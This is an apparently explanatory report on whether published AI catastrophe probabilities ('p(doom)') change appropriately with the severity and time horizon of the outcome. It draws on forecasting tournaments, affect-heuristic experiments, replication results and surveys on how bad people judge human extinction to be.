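# Testing whether AI risk estimates respond to severity and time horizon

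## What the test compares and what a flat answer might show

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence give a probability that it will cause a catastrophe, informally called p(doom). The number may be a forecast of how likely a definite event is, or it may express how alarming the person finds the prospect. One proposed way to tell which is to change the severity or time horizon in the question and see whether the number changes. Human extinction cannot be more probable than the death of a tenth of humanity, because extinction would include those deaths, and neither can be more probable within ten years than within a hundred. Most people who reasoned about the events themselves would give different numbers for different versions of the question, while someone who answered from dread might give much the same number every time.

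Public statements rarely allow the comparison, because different people are describing different outcomes over different periods. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, which works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon's period ended in three or four years, while Hubinger's runs to 2036. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks widened the outcome to "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and gave no number. Some older figures, which resurfaced that month in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*,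 are vaguer still. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10–20% chance of extinction but didn't specify a period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

Survey questions can be more specific. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question gives a date but combines two outcomes that some respondents wanted to separate. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad.

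### Why nobody can simply wait and see

The usual way to test someone's probabilities is to score them against what happens. As the psychologist Philip Tetlock explained in *Edge Master Class 2015* (2015), this requires a question that passes the "clairvoyance test", meaning that a person who could see the future could answer yes or no without asking what the question meant. "Really, really badly" is too vague to pass, but "All humans dead by the end of 2036" does. Forecasting tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. If humanity survives, a person who said 10% scores 0.01 and a person who said 1% scores 0.0001. If humanity does not survive, the 10% forecast would have the better score, but nobody would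 be left to calculate it.

Scoring also gives forecasters a reason not to let worry shift their estimates. Tetlock told the same audience that forecasters get worse accuracy scores if emotion, or concern for how they look, pushes their probabilities up or down. A public estimate of extinction carries no such penalty. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says the whole domain has "slow accuracy feedback" and is a poor fit for ordinary tournaments. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all.

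The test compares a person's answers with each other. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, distinguish two standards for judging probabilities. Correspondence is agreement with what happens, and coherence is agreement with the rules of probability. Varying the severity and the period checks coherence, or something close to it, so a person could pass and still give inaccurate figures. Most of the earlier research that Mellers and colleagues review found only weak links between the two standards, though in their own study people with outstanding records of accuracy did at least as well as the comparison groups on coherence tasks.

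### The Assad experiment

The best-known test of this kind, described by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner in *Superforecasting* (2015), concerns the government of Bashar al-Assad in Syria rather than AI. In early 2012 the government was facing a rebellion. It had well-armed supporters and strong regional allies, but its army was losing men to defection and the fighting had reached the capital. A forecaster might find these considerations about even and put the chance that the government will fall at 50%. That forecaster has ignored the time period. A government is much less likely to fall by tomorrow than within two years.

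The psychologist Daniel Kahneman predicted that most people would make this mistake, and Barbara Mellers, who ran the tournaments with Tetlock, tested it. Her team asked one randomly chosen group how likely the regime was to fall within three months and asked another group about six months. They tested both ordinary tournament forecasters and superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of each year's participants.

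We can estimate how far the answers should have differed by assuming that the risk was steady. A 40% chance of falling within three months leaves a 60% chance of surviving them. The chance of surviving six months is then 60% of 60%, or 36%, so the chance of falling within six months is 64%. The same calculation turns a 15% chance over three months into about 28% over six.

| Group | Answer for three months | Answer for six months | Six months if the risk is steady | Chance of falling in months four to six, given survival until then, that the answers imply |
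|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% | under 2% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | about 28% | about 11% |

The last column shows what a person would have to believe to hold both answers. It is reasonable for risk to fall over time, since a government that gets through a rebel offensive may be safer afterwards, and the superforecasters' averages fit a mild decline. The ordinary forecasters' averages fit a regime that has a 40% chance of collapse before the summer and almost no risk afterwards if it survives, which is hard to explain. The simpler reading is that these forecasters hardly took the period into account.

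This result is extreme. On the other pairs of questions in the same research, ordinary forecasters did respond to the change, though by less than they should have. (Tetlock has also described the Assad periods as six and twelve months instead of three and six, but the arithmetic is the same because the second period is still double the first.) The tournaments also covered events that the question writers judged to be between 10% and 90% likely, with answers due soon, so their results don't show whether superforecasters keep their advantage on remote catastrophes.

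### Carrying the test over to AI

The Assad questions differed in their *time horizon*, the period within which the event must happen to count. Questions about AI can also differ in *severity level*, how bad the outcome must be to count (for example, more than 10% of people dead, or everyone dead). Changing either one can produce *nested events*, where one event cannot happen without the other and so cannot be more probable than it. Extinction by 2036 is nested in extinction by 2100, and also in the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2036.

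Some pairs that look comparable are not nested. Extinction within a century and the death of more than 10% of people within a decade can each happen without the other, so a person may consistently rate either as more likely. Most public estimates are even harder to compare. Hubinger's view that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade does commit anyone who shares it to an answer above 10% on the Summit's question, because extinction by 2036 would count as extinction or disempowerment before 2100. Amodei's 25% has no such implication, because nobody can say which disasters it includes.

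*Flat answers* are probabilities that barely change when the severity level or the time horizon changes. The suspicion that they come from worry rests on two ideas from psychology. *Affect* is the positive or negative feeling that a thing calls up, such as dread at the thought of an AI disaster. *Attribute substitution* is answering a hard question by answering an easier one without noticing the switch. Together they give the following argument:

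1. A person who has to say how probable an AI catastrophe is finds the question hard, and answers instead from how worrying the prospect feels.
2. The two versions of the question call up about the same feeling.
3. The person therefore gives about the same number to both.
4. An observer who sees two similar numbers infers that feeling produced them.

The next section covers the evidence for step 1, that feeling can set a probability answer at all. The one after it covers whether extinction and lesser catastrophes feel alike, as step 2 requires. The report then calculates how far apart the numbers should be, because "about the same" in step 3 has no meaning without that difference. Later sections cover how to design a survey, how to check whether the parts of a disaster add up to the whole, and what existing surveys and forecasting panels show. The last sections deal with step 4, first by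 considering rival explanations and then by assessing how far the inference can be trusted.

Step 4 is the weak point because it infers feeling from flat answers, which might have other causes. In the Assad experiment, Kahneman expected flat answers for a reason unrelated to emotion. He thought people would replace "how likely is this within three months?" with "are the arguments for his fall stronger than the arguments against?" The balance of arguments is the same whatever the period, so the number is too. Kahneman does use emotion to explain flat answers in another case. Researchers asked households what they would pay to save migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average offers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman suggests that the offers followed the feeling that a picture of one drowning bird calls up.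 In both cases, flat answers are evidence that people relied on something that did not vary with the quantity in the question, but they don't identify what it was.

Strong feeling can also push a probability down. Tetlock recalls a tournament question on whether the medical teams examining Yasser Arafat's remains, years after his death, would find polonium. Some forecasters read the question as an accusation that Israel had killed him, took offense, and in effect answered no to the accusation. Tetlock says the teams did find polonium, and that the best superforecasters had already noticed it could have got there in several ways. Similarly, a person who finds talk of extinction from AI ridiculous might answer 0.1% to every version of the question. The test should treat those answers the same way as a string of 30%s, because both are equally flat.

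### Reversed, equal and sluggish answers

People who discuss these results often run together three findings that have different implications.

The most serious failure is a reversed order, in which the narrower of two nested events gets the higher probability. Kahneman calls this a violation of monotonicity. In one example, professional forecasters gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people than to a flood anywhere in the United States that drowns that many. Tetlock uses a similar pair about a dam collapse, and thinks the more detailed version appeals to people because it makes a better story. A person who gives both answers is incoherent, whatever their views about floods.

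If separate groups give the two estimates, no one has contradicted themselves, and the reversal may disappear once people see both versions together. This happened when researchers had sports-card traders bid on a set of good cards or on the same set with some poor cards added. Less experienced traders who saw only one set bid $4.05 on average for the smaller set and $1.82 for the larger. When traders saw both, the bids were $2.89 and $3.32, in the right order. A reversal also doesn't fit well with the argument above, which depends on the two versions feeling the same. If extinction gets a higher estimate than a catastrophe that includes it, and feeling is the cause, then extinction must have felt worse.

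Equal answers can be consistent, but they commit a person to specific beliefs. A person who gives 10% to the death of more than a tenth of humanity and 10% to extinction leaves no probability for a disaster that kills more than a tenth but not everyone. Someone could believe this, for instance because an AI system able and willing to kill that many people would probably go on to kill everyone else. Equal answers for a decade and a century likewise leave no risk for the other ninety years, which would suit a person who expects that by the mid-2030s either the disaster will have happened or the danger will have passed. If asked directly about these excluded cases, a person who holds such a view can say so, while a person who never considered them will probably want to change one of the numbers.

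Most disputes will be about answers that move in the right direction but not far enough. Kahneman reports the same dispute over surveys like the one about the birds. Defenders of the method produced experiments in which people offered more money for larger benefits, and he replied that the effects were far too small to make economic sense. Judging that requires a standard for how large the effect should have been. With AI, the standard depends partly on when the respondent thinks the danger will come and how they think a disaster would unfold. Suppose someone gives extinction a 10% chance within a decade and 12% within a century. These answers imply that, if humanity survives the first ten years, its chance of extinction in the following ninety is only about 2%. That may be too low, but the two numbers are consistent with each other, so anyone who objects has to argue from what could happen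 in those ninety years.

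## Why strong feeling could flatten probability answers

Worry can raise a person's probability estimates without flattening them. It flattens them only if it pulls the estimates for different outcomes or periods towards the same value. Suppose someone thinking calmly about AI would put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% within ten years and 20% within a century, and dread doubles both figures. The person will say 10% and 40%, which may be too high, but the second is still four times the first.

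The answers flatten if the prospect feels like a 30% danger whatever the period, and the person blends that feeling with calmer judgment. If judgment alone would give 5% for ten years and 20% for a century, a blend of four parts feeling to one part judgment gives 25% for ten years (four-fifths of 30% plus one-fifth of 5%) and 28% for a century. Someone who doubted their own judgment and moved their answers towards a middling figure could give the same two numbers, so the numbers alone aren't evidence that feeling was the cause.

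Psychologists have tested whether feeling affects judgments of risk, and whether that feeling stays about the same when the size or odds of an outcome change. But most of these experiments asked people for ratings, payments or choices rather than probabilities.

### Judging risk from a general impression

The *affect heuristic* is judging how risky or beneficial something is by how one feels about it. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) used it to explain a puzzle in surveys about hazards. Societies tend to forbid activities that are dangerous and useless, so among the rest, risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all. But people rate the things they see as more beneficial as less risky. For example, they see vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and smoking and food additives as the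 reverse. Finucane and colleagues suggested that people base both ratings on one overall feeling about the thing.

To test this, they gave just over 200 students at the University of Oregon short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits, which the passages made sound either high or low. The students rated both risk and benefit on ten-point scales before and after reading. If both ratings come from a single feeling, a passage about safety should also change the benefit rating, even though it doesn't mention benefits. This happened with nuclear power, where the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02 after students read about the industry's good safety record. Across all 12 combinations of passage and technology, changes in the rating that the passage addressed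 had a correlation of −0.75 with changes in the other rating, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

Individual students' ratings were much less regular than the averages. Only half of the passages moved the rating they were about in the intended direction. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time, and moved the wrong way 23% of the time. A group's averages can therefore show a strong pattern even when many people in the group show no sign of it, which makes it hard to diagnose one person from a pair of answers.

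The same researchers also asked 54 students in Western Australia to rate 23 hazards, either at their own pace or with a time limit of 5.2 seconds. For each hazard, they calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students. It averaged −0.12 without the time limit and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, it fell from 0.07 to −0.71. This fits the idea that people rely on feeling when they have no time to deliberate. It also suggests that the effect could be weaker in someone who has spent years thinking about AI risk than in a member of the public who first encounters the question in a survey.

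Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the passage experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The inverse relationship was at least as strong as before, with correlations of −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, but one of the four kinds of passage did not work as predicted.

| What the passage described | Rating it did not mention | Predicted change | Average change, in points on the ten-point scale |
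|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

The last row is the closest to the suspicion about AI forecasts, that bad feeling raises estimates of danger. A passage about low benefits makes a technology less attractive but gives no information about its dangers, and people who read one did not rate the technology as riskier. The low-benefit passages also failed for two of the three technologies in the original experiment. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of low benefits may not arouse much feeling. If so, the experiment hardly tested whether bad feeling raises risk estimates. They also cite earlier work in which photographs of houses in flooded regions raised people's sense of risk, but such photographs remind people that floods happen as well as upsetting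 them.

Their other reservation, which applies to the whole experiment, is that neither they nor Finucane and colleagues showed that feeling is the reason a change in one rating changes the other. Readers might infer from a technology's safety that it is well run and therefore useful, or they might take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Efendic and colleagues asked the American participants about their current mood and found a somewhat stronger inverse relationship among those in a more pleasant mood. This hints that feeling plays some part, but they only measured mood and did not change it. Others can rely on the finding, but its explanation remains open.

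### Feelings that do not grow with quantity

Even if feeling affects a person's estimates, they will still differ with severity if a worse disaster feels worse. In *Music, pandas, and muggers*, Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) proposed a reason why a worse disaster might not feel worse. They distinguished two ways of deciding what something is worth. In *valuation by calculation*, a person counts, so four of a thing are worth about four times as much as one. In *valuation by feeling*, the person reacts to the kind of thing it is, so the value jumps when the quantity goes from none to some and then hardly rises.

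Researchers tested the idea in an experiment with endangered pandas, which the later paper *Frozen by stress* summarizes. Participants said how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. When the researchers presented the pandas in a way that aroused feeling, the two groups offered similar amounts. When they used dots instead, the number of pandas made more difference. Offers were similarly flat in the survey about birds in oil ponds, but the panda experiment is better evidence that feeling is the cause because it changed only the presentation and kept the animals and numbers the same.

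Another of their experiments compared music books with cash as rewards at different monetary values. They expected the books to arouse more feeling and so make people less sensitive to how much the reward was worth. Feldman and Tam (2021) repeated this experiment in *Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) replication & extension* and again found that monetary value mattered less for books than for cash. The difference was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 2% in the original. FORRT's online atlas of replication attempts lists the overall outcome for *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* as mixed. These results support the idea that strong feeling makes people modestly less sensitive to quantity, but they give little reason to expect that anyone who feels strongly will treat all quantities above zero alike.

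Feelings can also grow stronger as the number of victims rises. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, more than 1,100 people rated their compassion for either one child in need or a group of eight. Compassion was higher for the group, although an earlier study had suggested that it can fall as the number of victims rises. The number of children accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, so compassion rose far less than eightfold. If dread of an AI disaster follows the same pattern, people who answer from feeling will give different answers for different death tolls, but the differences may be too small to reflect the difference in deaths.

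Applying these results to AI requires an extra step, because extinction differs from a smaller catastrophe in kind as well as in the number of deaths. People may have a separate feeling about the end of humanity, which would give them a reason to answer differently about the two. The experiments with pandas, books and children provide even less evidence about the time horizon, because they varied how much was at stake but not the deadline.

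### Choices that give less weight to the odds

A related line of research changed the probability of an event instead of its size. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argued that people respond less to differences in probability when an outcome arouses strong feeling. They built on prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles, in which each outcome counts according to a *decision weight* that may differ from its probability. One common formula for the weight is

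w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here p is the probability, γ measures how much the person responds to differences in probability, and δ raises or lowers all the weights together. If γ and δ both equal 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ drops to 0.3 and δ stays at 1, a probability of 5% gets a weight of 29%, 50% gets 50%, and 95% gets 71%. Making the outcome ten times as likely, from 5% to 50%, then less than doubles its weight. An impossible outcome still gets no weight and a certain one gets full weight, so the weight changes most sharply near 0% and 100%. Rottenstreich and Hsee claim that emotionally charged outcomes have a lower γ.

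Rottenstreich and Hsee's best-known evidence came from 40 people who chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When there was only a 1% chance of getting whichever prize they picked, 70% did. Someone who gives a 1% chance the same weight for both prizes has no reason to switch, because both have become less likely by the same factor. The switch makes sense if the kiss keeps more of its appeal than the money does when the chance is slim. They also argued that the odds matter less for the threat of an electric shock than for a loss of money.

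The kiss result did not replicate in a larger test. In *Many Labs 2*, a project in which many laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, Klein and colleagues (2018) gave 7,218 people the same choice. When the kiss was certain, 51% chose it, compared with 47% when the chance of getting it was 1%. The effect size d, where 0 means no difference, was 0.74 in the original study and −0.08 in the new one, a very small effect in the opposite direction. FORRT's record for *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* lists no other replication of the paper, so it includes no attempt to repeat the shock experiment.

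Better support comes from choices between medicines. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked 40 students at the University of Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, such as insomnia, depression and memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs that might cause these effects, and between pairs of gambles with the same probabilities in which they might lose the sums they had named. They also confirmed that each side effect would upset them more than losing the matching sum.

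Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever and the other a 10% chance of causing insomnia. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives an expected loss of 3 francs for the first drug and 2.50 for the second, so the second is better. A student who looks only at the worst thing each drug could do will choose the first, because the student minds fever less than insomnia. Pachur and colleagues constructed many of the drug pairs so that these two methods would give opposite answers.

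With money at stake, the multiplying method best fitted the choices of 60% of the students, and the worst-outcome method, which ignores probability, best fitted those of 5%. With side effects, the figures were 30% and 45%. On average, students reversed their preference between a drug problem and its money equivalent 46% of the time. The contrast was larger in a repeat with 96 students, where the share who seemed to multiply fell from 73% with money to 20% with side effects. Another study, on hotel amenities, found a similar but weaker shift with pleasant outcomes.

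However, "ignores probability" overstates what the students did. In the repeat, they had to click on boxes to reveal the outcomes and probabilities, so Pachur and colleagues could count what each person looked at. Students opened the probability boxes about 5.5 times per problem for money and 4 times for side effects. They also opened the outcome boxes less often for side effects, so the probabilities' share of all clicks only fell from about 50% to 47%. The prospect theory formula fit the side-effect choices about as well as the worst-outcome method did. The students may therefore have still used probabilities when choosing between side effects, but given them less weight.

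In *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, Suter, Pachur and colleagues (2015) gave the same kind of problem to 23 people in a brain scanner and again found a weaker response to probability for side effects than for money. Activity in some of the brain regions that were more active during the money choices also tracked how much weight each person gave to the probabilities. The sample was small, and the study isn't fully independent confirmation because two of the researchers had worked on the earlier studies.

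The difference between drugs and money could also arise because money is easier to multiply by a probability. Anyone can take 10% of 25 francs, but it is much less obvious how to take 10% of a week of insomnia. Students may have compared the side effects directly because the multiplication was awkward, not because the side effects upset them. Matching each side effect to a sum doesn't remove the problem, because the students saw the sum only in the money version.

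### From choices to stated probabilities

The medicine studies are the best evidence here that emotionally charged outcomes weaken the influence of probability on choices, but they don't show whether strong feeling changes the probabilities people estimate. Pachur and colleagues told the students the probabilities, so a student who chose as if 5% and 15% were the same could still have reported both figures correctly. In the prospect theory formula, the probability is given, and γ only affects how much it counts in a choice.

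The test for AI forecasts asks people to estimate the probability themselves, instead of giving them one and observing their choices. Someone might believe that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within a decade and a 10% chance within a century, and find either figure so alarming that they would support the same precautions. Another person might answer 10% for both periods out of dread, yet use odds carefully when someone else supplies them. Evidence that people's choices are insensitive to probability therefore doesn't show that their own estimates would stay the same when the time horizon changes.

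Finucane and colleagues (2000) wrote that feeling may serve as a cue for many important judgments. Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005) restated the theory in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* and added in parentheses that these include judgments of probability. This is a reasonable extension, but the passage experiments don't establish it, because they asked how "risky" a technology was. A person can rate nuclear power 8 out of 10 because they think an accident is likely, or because they think one is unlikely but would be terrible. A change in the rating could therefore reflect a change in perceived likelihood or in perceived severity. Questions about AI have to measure the two separately, which a riskiness scale doesn't do.

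Research on particular emotions comes closer to supplying the missing link. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner compared people's fear and anger with their optimism about future events. A later replication found the predicted relationships for optimism overall and for positive events, but not for negative events, the kind that matters here. Even a clear result would have concerned how fearful a person generally is, not the dread that a particular disaster evokes. It would also have concerned how high people's estimates are, and a fearful person can give high answers that still differ by as much as they should, as the doubled figures of 10% and 40% show.

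In the Assad experiment, the probabilities that people produced themselves were flat, but the published comparison includes no information on how the forecasters felt. The studies of feeling mostly measure something other than probability.

A study that combined the two would have to change how people feel about a disaster without giving them new information about how likely it is, then ask for the probabilities of two nested events and check whether the answers moved closer together. None of the experiments described here did all of this. It would be easier to ask people for their probabilities and how worried they are, but much less informative. If worried people gave higher numbers, the study couldn't show whether worry raised their estimates or they were worried because they thought the disaster was likely.

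## How people judge extinction against lesser catastrophes

If dread explains flat answers as described earlier, extinction and a lesser catastrophe must evoke about the same amount of dread. In the closest research, people judged how bad each would be rather than how much they dreaded it. That research grew out of a thought experiment by the British philosopher Derek Parfit.

### Parfit's two differences

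In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and 99% dead, but he believed that the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

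His reason was that extinction would cut off humanity's future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, he wrote, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total happiness in them, would agree with him because extinction would prevent so much future happiness. Others would agree because they care about science, art and justice, whose greatest achievements may still be to come.

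Someone who cares only about the number of people killed would give the opposite answer. The first war kills 99% of humanity and the second kills everyone, so the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars.

### Testing Parfit's guess

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put the question to about 2,500 people from the British public, the American public and the student body at Oxford. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations. They also lowered the death toll of the lesser catastrophe to 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% dead worst then chose which difference was greater "in terms of badness", the one between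 no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Those who chose the второй difference counted as finding extinction *uniquely bad*.

In the British sample, 213 of the 257 people who saw this basic version gave the expected ranking. Only 23% of those 213 found extinction uniquely bad, so Parfit had guessed correctly. Other participants, assigned at random, saw one of four variants. The students saw only the basic version and the variant with a good future.

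| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| Basic, with a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Humanity has a long and very good future unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues expected people to feel less for zebras than for humans, and less about sterility than about death, and therefore to pay more attention to the loss of the species. The results matched this prediction, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance. But the researchers inferred the role of feeling rather than measuring it. Someone who believes, on reflection, that a zebra's death matters less than a person's would change their answer in the same way, even if their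 emotions stayed the same.

The reminder was that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people and go on to a long future, but could not recover from losing everyone. Participants could have worked this out for themselves, so the rise from 23% to 50% suggests that many had not thought about it.

The last version added that humanity would live for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression, and that if 80% of people died, humanity would first return to its original size. These additions changed two things at once, the prospect of recovery and the quality of the future. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, called this version a very strong manipulation and said that a weaker one might persuade fewer people. The Unjournal, an organization that commissions evaluations of research, wondered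 whether it was "a bit like leading the witness".

If we take the British figures at face value, participants fall into four groups of about equal size. A quarter find extinction uniquely bad without prompting, a quarter do so when reminded of the long term, and a quarter do so only when promised recovery and a wonderful future. The last quarter think the first difference is greater even then. This breakdown assumes that the added text never pushed anyone in the other direction and that nobody agreed just to be cooperative.

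### How much worse extinction has to be

Most participants' choice of the first difference doesn't mean that they find extinction and the death of 80% equally bad. Call the badness of the lesser catastrophe b and the badness of extinction e, and let no catastrophe count as zero. The first difference is then b and the second is e − b. Someone who says that the first is greater is saying that

e − b < b, which means e < 2b

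In other words, extinction is less than twice as bad as the death of 80% of people. It could be equally bad or 1.9 times as bad. A person who counts only deaths would judge it 1.25 times as bad, since 100 is 1.25 times 80.

Questions about AI risk often set the lower severity level at the death of more than 10% of people. Extinction would kill ten times as many people as a catastrophe that kills 10%, so the two may feel different even to people who feel much the same about the death of 80% and the death of everyone.

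The public's answers may also be a poor guide to the views of people who work on these risks professionally. Schubert and colleagues recruited 71 people who named reducing threats to humanity's survival as their most important cause, using groups devoted to the subject and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. In the basic version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad, meaning more than twice as bad as the death of 80%. The sample is tiny, but people who publish their own p(doom) probably have more in common with these respondents than with the general public. If they give flat answers, they are unlikely to be doing so because the two outcomes seem equally bad to them.

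### Whether people put extinction first

Schubert and colleagues also asked 183 Americans about extinction on its own. 78% said it would be bad, and on average respondents rated funding work to prevent it as more important than funding areas such as education and health care. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found similar views on whether extinction would be bad, but mixed evidence on how highly people prioritize preventing it. In two American surveys and one Chinese one, between 66% and 70% said extinction would be bad, and most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad. When one American group considered the subject by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". When another group of 251 ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind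 health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%, so neither thought it almost impossible. But they said the chance would have to be 30% and 40% respectively for preventing extinction to become the top priority.

In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues tried to make the scale of extinction more vivid. Half of the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. They then answered the same question about extinction. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not detectably change how people would divide resources between extinction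 and other problems. This might suggest that the two answers don't both come from a single feeling about extinction, though the comparison may have changed how people reasoned about the threshold without changing how they felt.

### A moral view about the people who die

Another possible reading of the answers to Parfit's question is that people who choose the first difference think catastrophes are bad because they harm the people alive at the time. As Coleman and colleagues note, some ethical theories treat extinction as bad only because of the suffering it would cause. The Unjournal took the results as evidence that people's gut attitudes are not "particularly extinction averse". One of Schubert and colleagues' findings fits this reading, since people who see little value in adding happy people have little reason to count the billions never born as a loss. Their participants were asked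 whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the neutral midpoint of 4.

However, a reminder about the long term shifted many of these answers more than it should shift a settled moral conviction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post about the paper of the same name, Schubert (2019) concluded that the public's views on how bad extinction would be may be "relatively unstable".

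People also care about more than the victims when a question raises other considerations. Coleman and colleagues gave participants a list of reasons why extinction might be bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. In a separate study by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, people preferred a population of one million lasting 300,000 years to a population of one billion lasting 300 years. The total number of people and their happiness were the same, so the preference must have been for humanity to last.

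Some participants probably held a considered view about the victims, and others probably had not thought beyond them. Neither is a reason to think extinction is as probable as a lesser catastrophe. A homeowner may believe that losing the whole house to a fire would be hardly worse than losing four-fifths of it, and still think a fire is much more likely to destroy at least four-fifths of the house than all of it. We can infer similar probability estimates from similar badness only if we have evidence that how bad an outcome seems affects how likely people say it is.

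### When worse outcomes seem more likely

There is some evidence that people judge an outcome as more likely when it is more severe. Clelland and Haigh, in *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola*, call this a *severity bias*, in which people judge catching Ebola, for example, as more likely than catching Lyme disease. In an experiment described in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, people looked at a grid in which some cells represented bad apples and estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick one at random. They gave higher estimates when the bad apples were fatally poisonous than when they were only sour. Professionals may do something similar. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, a study of Southeast Asian weather forecasters, those who classified an event as more severe also tended to classify it as more likely, in every country studied.

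Dread could flatten people's estimates even if extinction feels much worse to them than a lesser catastrophe. Suppose a person's calm estimates would be 10% for the death of more than a tenth of humanity and 2% for extinction. If dread quadruples the second estimate but doesn't affect the first, the person will say 10% and 8%. The answers end up close together because the person dreads extinction so much more. Dread can also flatten answers when both outcomes feel equally bad.

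It is less clear that feeling causes the bias. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, argued that people's probability estimates shift because they misattribute their arousal. FORRT's atlas lists one later attempt to replicate this, by de Molière and Harris (2016). It failed, and their analysis of the combined evidence favored no effect. People might also overstate the chance that an apple is poisonous because overestimating a deadly risk is safer than underestimating it.

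### Using a good future to test the number

Researchers could run a more direct test using the good-future version of Parfit's question. A description of the wonderful future that humanity will have if it survives makes extinction seem worse, but gives no direct evidence about whether humanity will survive. Researchers could show this description to a random half of participants, then ask everyone for the probability of extinction by 2100. The description should raise people's estimates if they answer from dread and it increases that dread, but should have no effect if they are making a forecast.

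The size of the rise would depend on how much people rely on feeling. In the earlier example of four parts feeling to one part judgment, if the description raised the feeling from 30% to 40% and calm judgment stayed at 5%, the answer would rise from 25% to 33%. With the proportions reversed, it would rise only from 10% to 12%, a change that a small survey could easily miss.

Asking about a lesser catastrophe, the death of 80% of people, would also help. In the good-future version, humanity recovers from that catastrophe and goes on to a wonderful future, so the description makes only extinction a greater loss. Dread should therefore raise the estimate for extinction more than the estimate for the lesser catastrophe, narrowing the gap between them. If both rose equally, the description may have caused general alarm, or participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted.

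The description might also give a careful forecaster reasons to change the estimate. A civilization that can end war and depression seems competent enough to avoid destroying itself, which suggests a lower risk. But Schubert and colleagues report an argument for a higher one, that technology powerful enough to create such a future could also cause extinction. To limit these inferences, the other half of the participants could read about an equally long future that is about as good as the present. The researchers should tell both groups that each description applies only if humanity survives.

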